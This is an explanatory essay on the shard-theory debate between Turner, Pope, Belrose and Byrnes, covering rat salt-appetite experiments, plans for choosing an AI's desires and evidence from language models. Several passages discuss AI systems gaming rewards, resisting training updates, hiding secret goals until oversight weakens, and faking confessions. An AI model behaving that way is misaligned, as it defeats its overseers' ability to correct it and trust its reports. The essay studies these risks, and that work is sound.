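Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model in which the brain recalculates the lever's pull at the moment the rat meets it:

pull now = (learned value + log κ) + γ × value of what follows

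κ represents the current state of the brain and body, and γ is again a discount factor. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and salt shortage raises log κ to 5, the first term becomes +3. The effect also has to be specific to salt, since the other levers didn't gain value. Robinson and Berridge therefore think the rats used a memory of the salty taste that the lever predicted, separate from the memory that the taste was unpleasant.

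Byrnes attributes the result to the innate override in his model, which switches the same prediction of salt from bad to good when the body is low on salt. He had written about the experiment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, but he now tells readers to use the 2024 account because the older post contains many mistakes.

Turner conceded the point in a 2022 comment. A reader had asked how shard theory explains the rats, and also female mammals that avoid or even kill the young of their species until pregnancy changes their brains. Turner answered that theories with more hardcoded behaviour predict both results more strongly. He wrote that a version of shard theory with only reward and predictive learning "loses points", unless he had missed one of its implications.

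Past reinforcement might still explain the rats. Byrnes points out that they had probably been slightly short of salt at times, and that some of their food probably tasted slightly salty. Their value function could have learned that salt is good when the body needs it, and extended this to the much stronger taste. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it is worth checking. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a drive function to a standard RL agent, which makes the agent's behaviour depend on how far its body is from balance. This keeps the RL framework, but the drive function is an innate component of the kind Byrnes wants.

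Other experiments show that innate control is limited. In one that Byrnes discusses, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When researchers tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, the rats didn't favour the lever. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the test pressed it much more. In a related study, rats trained while hungry kept pressing a food lever when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

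Byrnes suggests that predictions of bodily reactions fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the general prediction of valence extends further ahead in time. For example, the psychologist Anthony Dickinson once ate watermelon in Sicily and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off happily to find more watermelon, and felt nausea only when he came close to the stalls. Byrnes added in January 2026 that some predictions of bodily reactions in people seem to extend further ahead than this story suggests.

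If he is right, both sides are partly correct. An innate circuit can reverse a learned aversion when the outcome is seconds away. For longer plans, the animal relies mostly on what past rewards have taught it, and its learned habits can persist after the need has gone.

### Two plans for choosing an AI's desires

Turner and Byrnes each sketched how engineers might use such a learning process to give an AI a particular desire. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022) described training an AI to make a great many diamonds, a goal that is easier to specify than human values. The scenario counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, because it tests only whether designers can choose what an AI wants.

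The AI first learns about the world by prediction and by imitating people, some of whom are looking for diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs. The update should strengthen a simple rule, "if a diamond is near, approach it", which uses the AI's existing concept of a diamond. This happens before the AI understands that it is in training, so it can't behave well merely to protect some other aim.

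The trainers next set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. They also reward gambles that bring more diamonds on average. Reward keeps strengthening the diamond shard as the AI becomes more capable. Eventually the AI understands its own training and avoids updates that would make it care less about diamonds. It still has weaker shards for power, games, human approval and reward, and these and the diamond shard settle into a common policy in which diamonds dominate.

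Turner presents this as a plausible story, not a forecast, and lists several places where it could fail. The AI might not form the concept of a diamond, or the reward might strengthen some other concept. Its old desires might also no longer apply if its picture of itself changes, for instance when it discovers that it runs on a server farm and isn't a single robot. He expects the problem to be harder for human values.

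One commenter doubted the reliance of Turner's story on early training. The commenter argued that each update may strengthen every feature that would have helped, not just the diamond concept, and that very large networks may depend less than small ones on the order of their training. Another objection is that this training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, not an AGI. Turner partly answers this by relying on extensive pretraining and varied tasks, but he offers no evidence that the desire for diamonds would survive as the system became more capable.

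In March 2023, Byrnes proposed a plan for "mediocre alignment" that involves changing the value function more directly. The plan is for a model-based agent that has already learned a world model. The designers choose a concept such as human flourishing and find the pattern of activity that represents it, perhaps by recording what becomes active when the AI encounters the phrase. They then change the value function so that this pattern scores highly, and the AI should start to favour plans that seem to involve human flourishing.

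The plan doesn't need a long series of well-chosen rewards, but it depends heavily on the concept the designers find. The AI's idea of human flourishing may be a loose association with the words, and it may lead to strange judgments about futures unlike anything in the training data. The AI may also have other desires that conflict with its desire for human flourishing. Like Turner's plan, this one works only if the desire survives further learning and the AI's reflection.

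In August 2025, Byrnes described a more general trade-off between under-sculpting and over-sculpting an AI's desires. Each reward reshapes what the AI wants. Too much reshaping fits its desires so closely to the reward function that the AI exploits every mistake in the function. Stopping the updates or blocking some of them can prevent this, but the AI's desires then depend on accidents of early training and may extend badly to new situations. Turner's diamond AI stops its own updates when its desires are supposed to be good enough. Byrnes considers finding that point a large part of the problem.

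*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewarding only good results is enough. The researchers told a language model to cheat on its tasks and discarded every answer that did. They then trained the model on the honest answers, with the instruction to cheat removed, and it became more likely to cheat. The reasoning behind those honest answers had mentioned cheating more than usual, and the training strengthened that reasoning as well.

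This fits Turner's claim that designers should look at which thoughts an update strengthens. Readers disagreed about how much credit shard theory deserved for the result. One argued that the result follows from how policy gradient methods work, and that the good parts of shard theory mainly explain those methods to safety researchers. Another doubted that safety researchers had needed the explanation, but thought they had neglected the idea of shaping an AI's desires by choosing rewards carefully. The experiment doesn't distinguish shards from a single value function, since either could learn from the reasoning as well as the answer. But it shows a difficulty for Turner's diamond plan, because trainers who reward an AI for reaching a diamond may also strengthen whatever else it was thinking on the way.

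## 2023: do human values show that aligning AI is easy?

### Minds that already care about things

Turner's diamond plan followed from an argument he had published in July 2022, which used an idea of Pope's. Safety researchers had long asked how to make an AI value something simple, such as real diamonds, and some of their proposals started from AIXI, the theoretical reward maximizer. Turner thought this was the wrong place to look, because nobody knows whether a variant of AIXI could care about diamonds at all. Some people already care about diamonds, and genes, learning and experience somehow produced that attachment, so there is definitely a mechanism to find.

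Pope suggested asking how people get past whatever alignment problem a researcher is worried about. For example, an AI might stop caring about an object when its picture of the world changes, but people who learn that dogs consist of atoms go on loving their dogs. Turner imagined aliens who had built computers out of protein and given some of them human values. Alignment researchers would make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it, and he thought they should take the same interest in people.

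His claim was about mechanisms. He explicitly declined to argue that alignment will probably work for slightly superhuman AI because it works well enough for people and dogs. He also allowed that human values might depend on special features of the brain, which researchers would then need to identify. His claim was much weaker than the claim that alignment is easy, and Byrnes could accept nearly all of it, since he studies the brain for similar reasons.

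A commenter objected that much of what makes people treat each other well wouldn't carry over to AI. People have roughly equal power, and the strong may fall ill, so even they have a reason to support norms that protect everyone. An AI that could always destroy its opponents would have no such reason. Pope replied that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight led to machines that can. Other commenters pointed to loving parents and to vegans, who care about beings far weaker than themselves. These examples show that such concern is possible, but not how often a new kind of mind would develop it.

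Pope also offered a calculation. People vary widely in how well they treat others, and he thought this was a reason for optimism. Picking the best of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection, because each bit halves the field and

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10

He reasoned that if it takes so little selection to get from a median person to an exceptionally good one, the processes that make people good could probably go further.

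The arithmetic is right, but bits measure how rare a person is, not how good they are. If kindness follows a bell curve, someone at the one-in-1,000 level is about 3.1 standard deviations above average. Another 10 bits of selection raises that to about 4.8, at one in a million, and 10 more raises it to about 6.0, at one in a billion. Each step gains less than the one before. Selection also needs a way to recognize kindness. If test scores correlate at only 0.5 with real kindness, people who score 3.1 standard deviations above average on the test are, on average, only about 1.5 above average in kindness.

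A bigger problem is that all 1,000 candidates are human, so they already have whatever innate rewards people share. The calculation leaves out the selection needed to get from trained minds in general to the median person, which is what an AI designer most needs to know about.

### Evolution or a single lifetime

Pope used the example of how humans form values to argue for optimism about aligning AI. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) answered him point by point and put the risk of doom at around 5%. Byrnes and Turner gave Pope feedback on the post.

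Yudkowsky often uses evolution as a warning. It selected people for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception and love ice cream, which didn't exist when their tastes evolved. An AI might likewise end up wanting something other than what its training selected for. Pope thought this compared the wrong things. He divided learning into three levels:

| What the level does | In people | In an AI |
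|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations |

Evolution acts on the genome and has very little direct influence on the connections in the brain, which each person must form from experience. Gradient descent changes an AI's weights directly. Pope therefore compares a training run to one person's lifetime rather than to human evolution.

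On this view, people like ice cream because they ate it and it triggered a reward. Ancient and modern people are separate learners with different experiences, rather than one mind trained in one setting and tested in another, so the difference between them is weak evidence about how one trained AI will behave in a new setting. Pope's practical lesson was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He granted that this isn't easy, especially when developers use learned reward functions whose details they don't know.

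Pope saw another advantage for AI developers. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them value it. A modern AI has a concept of human values, and its training text contains many examples of people acting on them. Pope thinks data shapes a mind more than architectural details do, so he expects training on human text to produce something fairly close to a human mind.

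Critics in the comments asked whether his lesson was just to use the correct reward function. One pointed out that an AI will eventually leave its curated training data and operate in the real world. If it keeps learning there, its designers, like evolution, will have chosen the mechanism that gives out rewards but not the individual rewards.

Pope's comparison better explains what a particular learner comes to want, and Byrnes also centres his account on within-lifetime learning. But avoiding rewards for bad actions isn't enough. Turner and his colleagues found that training a model only on honest answers made it cheat more.

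The same comparison matters for predictions of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its alignment might not survive. People who expect one often argue that human abilities shot ahead after evolution, a slow process, built brains that learn much faster. In April 2023, Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for such a jump in AI. He had already disputed the related idea that AI will leap ahead once it can learn while it runs. He noted that DeepMind could have programmed its Go-playing system, AlphaGo Zero, to update itself during games instead of only after them. Current systems can learn continuously, though less well than people, and he expected steady improvement.

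### "AI is easy to control"

Late in 2023, Pope and the AI researcher Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that most children grow up reasonably kind and absorb the values of their culture, even though parents can't see or edit a child's brain and so have only crude tools, such as rewards, punishments and role models. AI developers can inspect every weight, change the weights by gradient descent, choose everything the AI sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment. Pope and Belrose concluded that these methods should work on AI, since they are far better than the ones that work on children.

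Byrnes replied on 1 December 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He was much more pessimistic, partly because he thought people might not use a safe method even if one existed. He expected some people to build an AI that badly wants a particular result, perhaps to make money or win a war, and others to do it out of curiosity. If that desire outweighed the AI's habits of obedience and the AI was capable enough, people would lose control of it.

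Belrose, speaking only for herself, replied in the comments that the 1% figure left out misuse, and that decent people have kept dangerous ones more or less under control for millennia. Another commenter cited the transatlantic slave trade as evidence that this control has often failed. Byrnes wouldn't count most of his cases as misuse. He calls it an accident when a careless developer who never wanted anyone to die loses control of an AI. Part of the gap between the 1% figure and his own pessimism therefore comes from counting different outcomes.

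He also rejected the comparison with parents. He thought children mostly become kind because evolution gave them drives that make them want to fit in, imitate others and care about them. Crediting parents with this kindness seemed to him almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts, though parents can do damage by starving or isolating a child. If he was right, the success of crude parenting is little evidence that crude methods would work on a learner without those drives.

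#### Secret desires

Pope and Belrose had argued that an AI's secret plan to kill people couldn't survive training, because gradient descent would dismantle the circuits behind the plan and use them for something that improves performance. Byrnes answered that a person can keep a secret desire for years, while thinking millions of thoughts, without the brain erasing it. He guessed that this is because the brain edits desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which is much cruder than gradient descent. Belrose asked why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire, and how Byrnes knew that it wasn't doing so.

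The human example shows that a learning system can leave an unused desire in place, though Byrnes's own explanation implies that this needn't hold for gradient descent. Pope and Belrose's argument works only if the secret plan takes up capacity that would earn more reward if used for something else. But an AI that behaves well so that developers will deploy it earns reward because of its hidden aim, so training may strengthen that aim.

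#### Thinking and continuous learning

Control over what an AI sees is also less useful if the AI can learn by thinking. Byrnes gave the example of lying in bed, staring into space, and working out something important about string theory. Someone who controlled what he saw and heard would not have controlled what he learned.

He made a similar point about repeated experiments. Developers can test a language model, reset it and test it again. A brain-like AI would change its own weights as it worked, so even reading the morning newspaper would make it slightly different from the system they had tested. Belrose replied that developers could let the AI learn in various environments during testing. She said that continuous learning is less stable, but that the instability harms an AI's abilities as well as its alignment. She wanted a specific argument that it would harm alignment more, and in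 ways that testing would miss.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought Byrnes was overstating the problem. He argued that if someone had spent a year reading his thoughts and running controlled experiments on him, their predictions about him would mostly still hold after he read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper but said the relevant changes happen over years. He imagined that employers could clone any adult. Many would clone a capable generalist and let the clone learn the job, because no catalogue of people could contain an expert in every combination of skills. He expects companies to use AI the same way, so that each copy keeps learning in a setting nobody tested.

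Belrose's proposal would catch changes that appear quickly. It would help less with changes that take years or depend on situations developers can't reproduce. But Byrnes showed only that tests on an earlier version of an AI leave open whether its values will get worse as it learns, not that they usually will.

#### Which kind of AI

Byrnes's broadest objection was that the essay took its evidence from current language models. A pretrained language model produces the text it predicts, so it imitates people without needing to want to, whereas people imitate others because past rewards have made them want to. The code of a brain-like AI would also keep what the AI expects separate from what it wants. Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if the most powerful future AI was trained in a meaningfully different way. He later clarified that they could still argue that such an AI would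 be easy to control, but would need to write a new essay.

Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models. She thought it applied to almost any AI whose circuits developers can update directly, and she doubted that beliefs and desires are cleanly separate even in people. Byrnes found many of the optimistic claims plausible for future AI trained like today's language models, but he also found more pessimistic accounts plausible and left that question to others.

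Even for language models, the essay's argument had to extend to AI smarter than people. The essay proposed that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt replied that this works only if each generation is strongly aligned. He said developers might instead settle for safeguards that stop an AI from causing a catastrophe while it does useful work. If all AIs smarter than people were secretly misaligned, they could wait until their tasks were too hard for people to check, and developers could no longer rely on one generation to help control the next. Sam Marks, another commenter, agreed and thought a risk estimate below 1% was too low without a concrete argument that the essay's proposal would work.

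### Which rewards make people kind

The answer depends largely on what makes people kind. Byrnes thinks that kindness depends on particular innate rewards. If he is right, an AI without those rewards is like a person who grew up in a loving home but was born without the drives that give such a home its usual effect. One commenter cited psychopaths with normal upbringings as evidence that such people exist. These cases are fair evidence that a good upbringing isn't always enough, but they don't establish that what is missing is a reward, since genes can also affect how people learn.

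Pope and Belrose emphasized that innate human drives are relatively simple. Byrnes agreed, estimating that the part relevant to compassion would probably take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (a rough outline of a program). But nobody knows what those lines are, so he didn't see why their simplicity should reassure anyone. Sotala suggested that researchers who can experiment freely on an AI should find a simple set of drives easier to reproduce than a complicated one.

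A commenter credited Turner with an argument that goes beyond his 2022 claim that people are worth studying. The argument is that if simple functions of the senses are enough to produce human values, many other simple functions would probably do so too. Evolution also probably found the human ones easily, which suggests that rewards don't have to be very precise.

Byrnes answered with AlphaZero, which learns chess from a simple reward function: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The trained system evaluates positions in very complicated ways. If a programmer swaps the plus and minus signs, the function is just as simple, but the system learns to lose. A simple reward can therefore produce complicated preferences, but they may be the wrong ones. The swap is an extreme case, as the commenter pointed out, and it doesn't show how much a small error would matter. Turner's argument requires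 kindness to survive many small errors. There is no direct evidence of whether it does in people, because nobody can raise children with slightly different innate rewards and compare them.

One possible way around the problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward function to predict which answers people prefer. Byrnes thinks this captures the preferences of adults, which are quite different from the innate drives that helped form them. He guesses that the drive behind laughter involves certain hormone levels and obscure signals in the hypothalamus. An RLHF reward function might learn what adults find funny, but it would have little in common with that circuit. RLHF could still succeed, and Byrnes said he might even agree that it captures adult preferences well, but its success would have to come from something other than copying human development.

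By 2025, Byrnes was concentrating on reward functions that judge only behaviour. The commenter had proposed training a reward function on labelled examples, including some designed to make a misaligned AI reveal itself. Byrnes replied that if the function rewards an AI for confessing to a plot, the AI may learn to confess to plots that don't exist. If it rewards confessions only when there is proof, the AI may misbehave to supply the proof, and hide other misbehaviour. To reward the AI for being honest about its intentions, developers would have to compare its statements with intentions they can't read.

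In Byrnes's model of the brain, rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, so an innate drive could in principle reward a kind thought that nobody else learns about. To copy that in an AI, developers would need to recognize the relevant thoughts. Access to the weights, which Pope and Belrose point to, could help if researchers learn to interpret them.

Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) applied the concern to a proposal by the RL pioneer Richard Sutton and a co-author, who had argued that future agents will learn from their own experience, with rewards based on signals from the world instead of human data. In the comments on his post, Byrnes included social instincts in the brain's reward function. An agent rewarded for profits, for example, would lack social instincts unless its designers found a way to supply them.

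Nobody has yet worked out how. *Reward Function Design*, a later introduction to the problem, offers five ways of thinking about it and acknowledges that its author doesn't have all the answers. Byrnes has remained pessimistic. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he agreed with about 90% of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI but disputed some of the reasoning.

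### Evidence from language models

Language models offer a partial test, because they have no innate social drives but learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell almost to zero on one test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Models also improved when trained on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

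These results support Pope's view that an AI can use moral concepts from human text and that the choice of training data matters a lot. They also count against any claim that good behaviour always requires humanlike innate rewards. But they don't support the simpler advice to reward good actions and avoid rewarding bad ones, because training on the right answers to the test cases helped less than teaching the model to think about other people's dilemmas.

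Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in the *Interpretability team priorities update* from Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That would be a serious weakness in an AI that keeps learning in situations its developers never tested. These narrow effects also resemble the context-dependent influences that shard theory describes, though poor generalization is common in machine learning and many theories would predict it.

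None of this tests the kind of AI that worries Byrnes most, and he doesn't dispute good results from models that mostly imitate people. He fears that someone will become confident about language models, add open-ended reinforcement learning in the real world, and assume that the original reasons still hold. He wants developers to re-examine those reasons from the beginning whenever the training method changes, even if the system still contains a language model.
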